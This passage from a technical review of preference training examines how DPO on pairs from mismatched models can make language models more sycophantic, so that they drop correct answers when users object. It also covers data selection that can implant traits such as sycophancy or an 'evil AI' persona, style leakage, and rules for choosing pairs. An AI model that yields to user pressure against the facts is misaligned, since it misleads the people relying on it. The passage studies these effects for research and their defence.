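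The prompts don't explain the increase, because Tülu 3's official DPO stage used the same prompts and lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept those prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write the responses, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

The SFT model gave in more easily than its 12.5% suggests. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. DPO therefore made the model give in to vaguer objections, but the model had already learned before DPO to give in when the user suggested an answer.

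### Rewarding whatever one model does more

If one model, $C$, writes all the chosen responses and another, $R$, writes all the rejected ones, the label records only which model wrote which response. Suppose we see two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and know that each model wrote one of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $C$ wrote $y_1$ is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

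This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $r(y) = \ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. DPO on such pairs therefore rewards a response for being more typical of $C$ than of $R$, whether or not it is better.

Blank and colleagues reasoned that the same should hold for giving in to objections. If the two models give in at rates $s_C$ and $s_R$, the student's rate should rise with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$. This is approximate because the formula describes responses to the training prompts, which almost never contain an objection. The student has to generalise from the two models' answers to other prompts.

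They trained 15 students on pairs from nine models in three families, with both responses in each pair from the same family. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of the pairs, with log-ratios calculated from the rounded rates.

| Chosen over rejected | Rate of chosen model | Rate of rejected model | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
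| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | +0.9 | 15.8% |
| Llama 8B over 3B | 44.9% | 26.3% | +0.5 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 26.3% | 24.2% | +0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The first student gave in almost three times as often as Qwen3 32B, the more sycophantic of its two teachers. The model trained to prefer three headings over two overshot in the same way. A developer who tested only the chosen model would have seen a fairly low rate, 13.6%, and might have expected no problem.

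Larger models often give in more, so the log-ratio could merely reflect the difference in size. The OLMo 2 pairs help separate these two factors because the smaller model is more sycophantic. The student's sycophancy rate rose when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses and hardly changed when the larger one did, which supports Blank and colleagues' explanation. But the Llama 3B and 1B models give in about equally often, and DPO on their responses still raised the student's rate from 12.5% to 21.9%, so some other difference between those two models must also matter.

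### Other losses and other tests

Replacing DPO with other losses that contrast chosen and rejected responses did not help. Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT model on Olmo 3's full preference data with six such losses, including IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The rates ranged from 32.4% to 44.5%, all at least as high as with DPO, though the highest figure is unreliable because that model gave no readable answer to about half of the objections. SFT, which had a smaller effect, does not use the rejected responses, so it can't amplify the difference between them and the chosen ones.

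Yang, Zehr and colleagues argued in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. They tested three model families after each stage of training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, DPO added only 2 to 4 points on each test.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers in mathematics and medicine | 60.5% | 63.8% |
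| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Flattering or evasive advice | 83.9% | 87.9% |

Across all three families and tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Some of Yang and colleagues' objections propose another answer, and Blank and colleagues found that the SFT model almost always gave in to objections of that kind. DPO can add less sycophancy on a test where the SFT model already gives in often. Both studies also found that Tülu 3's official DPO stage made the model less likely to drop correct answers. So DPO doesn't always cause sycophancy, and much of it can come from earlier training, but DPO on responses from a poorly chosen pair of models can still add a good deal.

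### Filters that found nothing to remove

The pairs that teach the habit are hard to find and delete. Only 4% of Olmo 3's preference pairs are conversations with more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact. In those, both responses made the correction and the chosen one was simply better written.

They also had a judge model check all 259,786 pairs for agreement with the user's views. It found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time. From these figures, one would expect training on the pairs to make the model less sycophantic.

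Blank and colleagues next tried a filter based on the model's internal activations. They computed the average difference between activations for the DPO and SFT models' answers on the sycophancy test. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected activations aligned with this average. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

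A second method, logit-linear selection, comes from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). It scores a pair by how much an instruction $s$ widens a model's margin:

$$w = M(x, s) - M(x)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the margin for the ordinary prompt and $M(x,s)$ the margin when the model is also told, for example, to yield to social pressure. A high score means the instruction would make the model favour the chosen response more. Blank and colleagues divided the score by the length of the two responses and trained students on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen3 pairs. With Olmo 3's own settings, these students were no more sycophantic than those trained on 25,000 random pairs. With more aggressive settings, the difference was less than 3 points. In an older preference dataset, the same method did pick out pairs that increased sycophancy.

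Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset. This could work if, for example, pairs pushed the model towards giving in by an average of 0.01 units, with a standard deviation of about 1 unit. A single pair would then push towards giving in 50.4% of the time, which is almost impossible to tell from chance. Over 100,000 pairs, however, the pushes would add up to about 1,000 units, while the random variation would add up to only about 316. Lecture notes from MIT similarly predict that weak correlations across fine-tuning data can add up to a change in behaviour.

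In this example, a score that measured each pair's push exactly could still identify pairs worth removing. So the filters failed either because all the pairs push about equally hard or because the scores measured something other than the push. The second explanation is quite possible for logit-linear selection, since Blank and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each response.

They also trained students on random subsets of the Qwen3 pairs. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, which is about the level of the official DPO model. A developer who randomly deleted most of Olmo 3's preference data could therefore still have the same problem. This doesn't prove that every pair contributes, because if only a few pairs were harmful, a random subset would still contain its share of them.

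Yang and colleagues' measurements are also consistent with a weak signal. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with agreeing with users, then used it to score the chosen and rejected responses in 1,553 of Olmo 3's pairs. The chosen responses scored slightly higher on average, but the median difference was zero, which suggests that some pairs contribute more than others. However, adding this direction to Olmo 3's activations changed the model's behaviour only weakly, so the direction may be a poor measure of agreement with users.

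### When filtering works

Filtering can work if the harmful examples are explicit. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire studied how OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests if they also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire ranked the 378,000 training pairs using the activation method that Blank and colleagues later tried on sycophancy. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and instruction following.

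In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen responses complied with harmful requests and the rejected ones refused, which left little doubt about the cause. But the largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping the four worst of the 20 models that had written the responses.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, saw a similar contrast in SFT. They fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, removed the tenth that seemed most responsible for a given habit, and repeated the training. For six of the seven habits, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid, this generally worked no better than removing a random tenth; the exception was refusal. Removing all bold markup from the training text didn't make the model use bold in fewer answers either.

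Training on coding problems alone also produced most of these habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of a typical assistant's character, and that almost any assistant data then brings them out. The same could be true of sycophancy, since Olmo 3 readily gave in to named answers before DPO. If so, the Qwen3 pairs may have strengthened an existing tendency, and no filter would find examples that taught it.

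### Style that gives away the author

Sycophancy is hard to see in the pairs, but style is not. Curci and colleagues derived how well a single style feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts which response is the chosen one. Suppose that the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones, independently of each other. A classifier that sees only this feature picks the response that has it, and guesses if both or neither do. It is right in two cases:

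- Only the chosen response has the feature, which happens with probability $p_c(1-p_r)$.
- Both or neither have it, with probability $p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)$, and the guess is correct, which happens half the time.

Adding these up gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r)$. If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the classifier can pick the response without it, so in general

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}$$

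If 80% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses use bullet points, the accuracy is 0.56 + 0.19 = 75%. The classifier uses no information about whether an answer is correct. More pairs from the same two models won't help, because $p_c$ and $p_r$ stay the same.

An average over the dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the rates are 80% and 30% for mathematics prompts but 30% and 80% for an equal number of coding prompts. Both rates are 55% over the whole dataset, but within each subject the feature still predicts the label with 75% accuracy, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from code.

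Real models can differ even more. Curci and colleagues used a simple classifier to tell which of two models wrote an answer to a school mathematics problem, based on 11 formatting features such as bold text and the symbols that mark the final answer. Its AUROC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, which they had picked as an extreme example.

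### Many generators against two

To find out whether this matters for training, Curci and colleagues started with the preference data made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which contains responses from many models ranked by a judge model. They then built five datasets with the same prompts, each using responses from just one larger and one smaller model. DPO on the original data raised the student's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. With the single-pair datasets, the score fell by 0.14 points on average, and the best of the five raised it by only 0.67.

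During training, the students nonetheless learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately with single pairs than with the original data. Their benchmark scores did not improve accordingly, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise the author. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style features and retrain, so they haven't shown that style caused the poor results. The single pairs also lacked the judge that the original data had.

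They therefore tested variety without using a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and, for each prompt, took the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. A model in the middle tier could write chosen responses for some prompts and rejected ones for others, so its style was no longer always paired with the same label. The table shows the average change in points on seven benchmarks.

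| Student | Single pairs | Nine models, no judge | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more models helped three of the four students, but closed less than 40% of the gap to the original data. Some of that improvement may come from the particular models added, which could have written better responses or differed more in quality. Adding models also can't remove a style feature that better models use more often, since that feature will still be more common in the chosen responses.

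Single pairs did worse here than in the work of Geng and colleagues, whose best pair matched the judged data for Tülu 3. The students and prompts differed, so how well single pairs work may depend on the setting.

### What a score for one pair cannot see

Both studies show a limit of scoring pairs one at a time. A pair in which only the chosen response has bullet points is harmless if the reverse is equally common in the dataset, but if most other pairs have the same contrast, the model can learn to favor bullet points as a shortcut. A score such as CHES, which is computed from the pair's text and a fixed model, would be the same in either case. Quality ratings have the same limitation, and the Qwen3 pairs would rate well because their chosen responses were usually better.

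The simplest way to check a dataset as a whole is to test the models that write its responses. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge select from a large pool. This works only for habits that the developer thinks to test.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a broader audit that uses a model's internal representations to find concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses across a dataset. Developers can then decide before training which of these concepts the model should learn. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a written prompt describing what a dataset would teach. The method recovered prompts about sycophancy and about an evil AI from preference data that logit-linear selection had picked to teach those traits. Olmo 3's Qwen3 pairs would be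 a harder test, because nobody selected them to make a model sycophantic.

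## Choosing which preference pairs to keep

Developers clean most preference data by scoring its pairs one at a time, which can't reveal a habit that is spread across a whole dataset. The published rules for choosing pairs also conflict. A method from February 2025 drops the pairs that are hardest for a model to learn, while a method from August 2025 keeps only the hardest. In its developers' own tests, each method usually beat training on all the data.

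### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) that models learn preference pairs in a fairly fixed order. They trained four models ten times each on different random subsets of UltraFeedback. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which the model reliably gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward. The order was much the same in all 40 runs.

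Testing a model after every step takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used the validation loss instead, which is the DPO loss on a pair for a model that has not trained on that pair. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They did this three times, which gave six models and three losses per pair, and averaged the losses for each pair. The correlation between this average and the learning order was about 0.93.

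Selective DPO trains a fresh copy of the model on the half of the pairs with the lowest validation loss, from easiest to hardest. Shuffling these easy pairs worked about as well, so the order matters little. With Mistral-7B, Selective DPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for plain DPO.

Gao and colleagues looked at what made pairs easy or hard in Argilla-7k, a smaller dataset. In the easiest pairs, the chosen response was a normal answer and the rejected one imitated an excited toddler, with giggling and bouncing. Pairs of medium difficulty had correct labels but required long sums or a translation from Japanese to Filipino. Some of the hardest pairs were mislabeled, with the toddler imitation as the chosen response.

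Wrong labels don't seem to be the main problem, though. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not stop the model from getting worse when training reached them. This test is crude because it also reverses many correct labels. In a more careful test on UltraFeedback, using a reward model to correct the labels that looked wrong raised plain DPO's win rate on Mistral-7B by only 0.3 points.

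Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. In support, they found that larger models could use more of the data. Performance peaked at 64% of the pairs for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and at 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

Filtering out hard pairs can make a model worse at a particular skill. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% on GSM8K's mathematics problems after SFT, 30.4% after plain DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues say the score dropped because the filter discards many mathematics pairs as too hard, and because the model often put a correct answer in a chatty form that the test did not accept.

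They also concede that the method favours longer responses. This may be why it did less well when Pang and colleagues retested it using the validation losses released by Gao and colleagues. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled first and raw second. The models were trained on UltraFeedback unless the table states otherwise.

| Tested by | Model | Plain DPO | Selective DPO |
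|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Mistral-7B | 15.1 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 28.9 |
| Gao | Llama-3-8B | 18.2 / 15.5 | 24.9 / 25.3 |
| Pang | Mistral-7B | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 |
| Pang | Llama-3-8B | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 |
| Pang | Llama-3-8B, Argilla-7k | 2.9 / 12.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 |
| Pang | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 5.6 |
| Pang | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, other data | 19.5 / 20.3 | 3.3 / 1.1 |

For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the raw win rate nearly doubled in the second test but the length-controlled rate fell slightly, which would fit a model that had mainly learned to write longer responses. The results in the last row are so low that they seem to reflect a failed training run rather than the selection. Pang and colleagues had less reason to tune this method well than their own, although they report making their best effort.

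### Keeping only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, score a pair with a model that has already gone through DPO and that model's reference model. The score is the implicit reward gap

$$\Delta = \hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)$$

and they keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The DPO loss on the pair, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, falls as the gap grows. If the same model did the scoring, this method and Selective DPO would therefore keep opposite ends of one ranking.

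| Gap $\Delta$ | Loss | Step factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ | Selective DPO | Smallest-gap selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | Keeps | Drops |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | Drops | Keeps |

Qi and colleagues justify their choice with the factor in the third column, which determines how much a pair changes the parameters. A pair with a small gap produces a larger training step, so they expect the model to learn more from it.

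This argument is weaker than it looks because the model that scores the pairs isn't the one that trains on them. For the trained model, every pair starts with a gap of zero and the same factor, 0.5. The factors differ only later, and the scoring model's gaps can at best predict how. A large step can also go in the wrong direction. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable because they mean the scoring model prefers the rejected response, but their method ranks the most negative gaps first, which makes it more likely to keep mislabeled pairs.

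They tested the method by training the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with DPO on four datasets. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% | "Selective DPO" 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 17.46 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 16.69 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.09 |

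The smallest-gap pairs beat random ones on every dataset, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. On Skywork, training on a random tenth of the pairs also beat training on all of them, so more than half of the method's advantage over full training came from using fewer pairs.

The last column isn't a fair test of Selective DPO. Qi and colleagues describe the method as picking pairs with a large margin and low reward-model uncertainty, but Gao and colleagues pick pairs by validation loss alone. Qi and colleagues also keep 10% of the data, instead of the 50% that Gao and colleagues keep.

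Training on so little data can make a model less accurate. When Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on all the pairs in Skywork, its accuracy was 83.5% on reasoning questions and 78.1% overall. With a random tenth of the pairs, accuracy was 63.4% on reasoning and 71.9% overall. With the tenth that had the smallest gaps, it was 61.4% on reasoning and 75.9% overall.

The selected pairs were also longer than average. To measure the effect of length, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest 10% of pairs. Its total accuracy was 73.0%, so length alone produced about a quarter of the gain over random selection.

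Scoring the preference pairs is quick if a suitable pair of models already exists. On Skywork, scoring the pairs and training on a tenth of them took 83 minutes, while training on all of them took 126. The choice of scoring models also made little difference, as three different pairs of models led to total accuracies between 74.9% and 75.9%. Gao and colleagues found that the choice mattered more, because a 7-billion-parameter model improved less with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the pairs than with its own.

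### Training differently on close pairs

Instead of discarding pairs with similar ratings, a developer can use their chosen responses for SFT. Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, does this with the ratings that come with a dataset, so it needs no extra scoring. They trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and found that DPO worked better the further apart the two ratings were. MixDPO therefore runs DPO on the pairs with clear rating gaps, starting with the largest, and then runs SFT on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5.

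Using SFT on the chosen response in a close pair makes sense if both responses are good. The preference label is then little better than random, but the chosen response is still worth imitating. SFT trains the model on it without lowering the probability of a rejected response that is nearly as good.

MixDPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 5.1% to 7.7%. However, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method also depends heavily on the threshold. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled rate dropped to 6.5%, and at 1.5 it was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. Skipping the final SFT stage also lowered the length-controlled rate, which suggests that the close pairs contain something useful, although SFT on other good responses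 might have helped just as much.

ComPO, the zeroth-order method that Chen and colleagues proposed as an alternative to filtering, defines closeness differently. A pair is close if the reference model gives both responses nearly the same log-probability:

$$\big|\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)\big| \le 3$$

Two responses can meet this condition and still differ greatly in wording or quality. After ordinary DPO on the other pairs, ComPO trains on the close ones without computing gradients of a loss:

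1. It makes a small random change to the output layer, which holds the token unembeddings.
2. It checks whether the change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The change counts as a success only if it does both.
3. It repeats this 1,600 to 1,800 times, adds up the successful changes and subtracts the others.
4. It keeps only the largest entries of the sum, about 1% of the layer's weights, and moves those weights in that direction. If no more than a fifth of the changes succeeded, it skips the step.

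ComPO differs from DPO in the second step. If a change lowers the log-probabilities of both responses but lowers that of the rejected response more, the DPO loss improves, but ComPO treats the change as a failure. ComPO also doesn't change the hidden embeddings, whose movement caused the damage in the one-token analysis.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without close pairs | The same, then ComPO |
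|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

Dropping the close pairs changed the win rate by at most 0.33 points, so close pairs, as defined here, made almost no difference to ordinary DPO. ComPO then added 1.1 to 2.9 points using only 100 of them. On Arena-Hard, however, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 14.4% with ordinary DPO to 10.5% with ComPO.

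Chen and colleagues also applied ComPO to a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with DPO on all the pairs. With more random changes per step, the model reached 27.0%, compared with 27.1% when they had held back the close pairs. Sorting the pairs therefore made no difference to that model, and the gain probably comes from the way ComPO updates it. ComPO needs little memory but many random changes, and 600 of them took about 50 seconds on 30 A40 processors.

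### Close in wording, far apart in quality

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, argue that a good pair has a large difference in quality and few other differences. Anything else that separates the responses, such as tone or length, is noise that the model might learn. Their score, the distance-calibrated reward margin, divides one kind of difference by the other:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

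Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is their edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair with a reward difference of 0.03, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 30 scores 0.0075/431, or about 0.000017. A pair with a reward difference of 0.02, an edit distance of 200 and a log-probability difference of 15 scores 0.005/216, or about 0.000023, so it ranks higher despite its smaller reward difference.

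Huang and Goyal trained models on datasets with different average DCRM scores. The correlation between a dataset's DCRM and the gain in AlpacaEval win rate was 0.59. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward difference alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference.

They then used the score to build pairs, choosing the two responses with the highest DCRM instead of those with the highest and lowest reward. Unlike most filters, this keeps the number of pairs the same, so the effect of choosing different pairs isn't confounded with the effect of changing the amount of data. With five responses per prompt from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the new pairs raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 15.5% to 17.4% and that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 19.4% to 21.7%.

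The score made less difference when Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on its own responses. In that setting, Huang and Goyal also removed each part of the formula in turn.

| How the two responses were picked | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.57 | 8.90 |
| Largest reward difference | 22.36 | 16.67 |
| DCRM | 22.41 | 16.07 |
| DCRM without edit distance | 24.04 | 14.61 |
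| DCRM without log-probability difference | 22.10 | 15.62 |
| DCRM without reward difference | 14.81 | 12.97 |

Picking the pairs with the closest responses, regardless of reward, lost most of the benefit of training. Adding closeness to a score that already included the reward difference gave almost no further improvement. The correlations, however, suggested that distance matters at least as much as reward. One possible reason is that in most of the datasets with the closest responses, a single model had written both responses, and such datasets may work better for other reasons.

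A comparison in the same paper supports this. Huang and Goyal took one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct for each prompt. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on these pairs raised its win rate from 14.2% to 20.0% when a reward model picked the chosen response. When they always chose Gemma's response, because Gemma is the stronger model, Llama's win rate fell to 10.3%. The trained models had learned stylistic differences between the two sources, such as Gemma's emojis.

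DCRM sometimes conflicts with Razin and colleagues' filter, which removes pairs that the model represents alike. The two rules agree on a pair of similar refusals, because neither refusal is clearly better, so the reward difference and the DCRM score should both be near zero. They conflict over pairs that are alike but differ in quality, such as a correct proof and a copy with one wrong step. Huang and Goyal's results don't show that such pairs are safe, because Huang and Goyal measured win rates on general questions, while Razin and colleagues measured refusals and the probability of the chosen responses.

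### Editing one response to make the other

Pairs with small differences can also be created deliberately. Huang and Goyal describe contrastive revision, a method by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues in which a stronger model edits the rejected response and the edited version becomes the chosen one. Both responses then have much the same structure, tone and length, and ideally differ only where the edit fixed something.

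The DCRM experiments suggest that pairs made by editing a response are useful only if the edit makes it clearly better, since pairs of similar responses without a reward difference did badly. Merely rewording a good answer would produce the kind of pair that lowered refusal rates on SORRY-Bench.

Even after a good edit, the words shared by the chosen and rejected responses can cause problems, and the riskiest edit is an early correction followed by a long copied passage. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed a new loss together with the revisions. Using a loss that helps keep the chosen response probable, or masking the shared words, seems a sensible precaution. The stronger model's style could also still mark the chosen response, though less than if that model had written all of it.

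### Random choice as a baseline

Researchers can also select pairs before labelling them. In online DPO, the current model writes new responses throughout training and a judge compares them. Labels cost money, so researchers have proposed asking the judge only about the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared such a rule with random choice, using the same number of labels for each.

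The rule, active preference learning, first keeps the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain, measured by the average negative log-probability of its own responses. It then picks the pairs whose two responses differ most in implicit reward, regardless of which has the higher reward. Oh and colleagues tested it on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

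The rule did not consistently achieve a higher win rate than random choice, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own fresh responses are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

The experiments also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With the weakest judge, some models won more than 70% of comparisons against their starting point but lost more than 10 points of accuracy.

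Active selection did help in one case. When Gemma-2B trained to be harmless with the weakest judge, it lost 12.4 points of accuracy on average with random selection (standard deviation 14.1), but 0.4 with active selection. The large deviation means that some random runs collapsed and others did not. Active selection seems to have prevented these collapses, though it did not produce higher win rates.

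These results cover only one rule, which chooses pairs before anyone has labelled them, so they don't refute methods such as Selective DPO. They do show why researchers should compare the pairs a rule selects with a random sample of the same size. Qi and colleagues made this comparison, and the random sample scored close to their own method.

### Letting a smaller model write the rejected responses

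A developer can also choose which model writes the responses. In distillation, where a student model learns from a stronger teacher, a common recipe uses the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that the student's own mistakes work poorly as rejected responses.

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each was trained with SFT on about 76,000 programming solutions by GPT-4o, then with DPO on 24,248 other problems. The chosen response was a correct GPT-4o solution, and the rejected one was a solution that failed at least one test. Only the source of the rejected responses varied. In all 18 combinations of student and smaller source model, training on the smaller model's failed solutions gave better results than training on the student's own, whether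 the student wrote them before or after SFT. Generating the smaller model's solutions also took between a hundredth and half as much computation.

Cai and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter student's own failures step by step with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of correct programs rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

Several controls help to explain the gain:

- Random gibberish as the rejected response did little better than more SFT on the chosen responses, except for the smallest student. So it isn't enough to have something to push down.
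- Real failures that Cai and colleagues had moved to the wrong problems still beat gibberish for every student, by up to 1.3 points. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the specific mistake.
- Even failures with their code tokens in random order beat gibberish, by 0.7 points for the 14-billion-parameter student.

Cai and colleagues also had each source write eight candidates per problem, then selected rejected responses by their probability under the student's reference model. They matched the more likely and less likely selections for length and the share of tests passed. Training on the less likely ones gave better results for every source. With candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 63.1% of the student's programs were correct after training on the less likely ones, compared with 61.9% for the more likely ones.

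The squeezing effect would suggest the opposite. Training lasted only about 95 steps, which may have limited the damage. Squeezing also does less harm if the model's most likely output is correct, as it may often be after SFT on correct solutions. The other risk is that the student's near-misses share correct steps with the chosen solution.

The result agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that a clear quality gap helps, and with Yan and colleagues' finding that a model gained little from pairing reference solutions with its own mistakes. But the result comes from tasks where a program can check every answer. When answers aren't checked, always taking the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from another can teach the student to recognise who wrote a response, as in Huang and Goyal's comparison.

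Cai and colleagues tried to predict which source would work best from how much the margin grew and how log-probabilities changed during training. Neither measure ranked the smaller models above the student, although the smaller models were better sources in every test.

### Why the rules disagree

Gao, Qi and Pang and their colleagues all call their score "difficulty", but they measure different things. Take a correct solution to a sum and a copy with a slip in the last line:

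- A careful judge would rate the two far apart, so MixDPO would use the pair for ordinary DPO.
- DCRM would rank the pair near the top, because the wording is also close.
- ComPO would hold it back from DPO if the model found both solutions about equally likely.
- If the scoring models couldn't tell which solution was right, Selective DPO would drop the pair and smallest-gap selection would favour it.
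- The CHES score of a near-copy is close to zero, so a filter would remove the pair if most others scored below that.

This can happen even when none of the rules is wrong, because ratings describe the responses, while the validation loss, the implicit reward gap and the CHES score describe how a particular model handles them. A correctly labeled pair with a large quality gap can still be too hard for a small model to learn.

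The choice of judge also makes scores hard to compare across papers. For plain DPO on Llama-3-8B, Gao and colleagues copied a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% from an earlier project. Pang and colleagues generated new answers with that project's released model, had GPT-4.1 judge them, and got 9.4%. Tülu 3's SFT model scored 2.6% in Qi and colleagues' tests and 12.7% in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between selection rules, so only comparisons within one paper mean much. Even those need some caution, because the researchers who propose a method also tune it and choose the settings for the methods they compare it with.

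Most selection rules also change the amount of data and the length of the responses. Selective DPO halves the dataset and smallest-gap selection cuts it by 90%, so training is shorter. That can help or hurt regardless of which pairs remain. Both also favour longer responses, which judges tend to prefer. MixDPO keeps every pair but changes the loss for some of them, so its gain isn't due to selection alone.

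Gao and colleagues saw a larger drop from hard pairs on UltraFeedback, which contains many wrong labels, than on the cleaner Argilla-7k. A rule that removes hard pairs may work on noisy data because it removes errors, but discard useful examples from a cleaned dataset.

| Rule | What it keeps | What it needs | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | The half of the pairs with the lowest validation loss | Six extra training runs, each on half the data | Chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k |
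| Smallest-gap selection | The 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap | A DPO-trained model and its reference model | Tülu 3 8B and a 2-billion-parameter reward model, on four main datasets |
| MixDPO | All pairs, with SFT instead of DPO on the closest | Quality ratings for both responses | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly on UltraFeedback |
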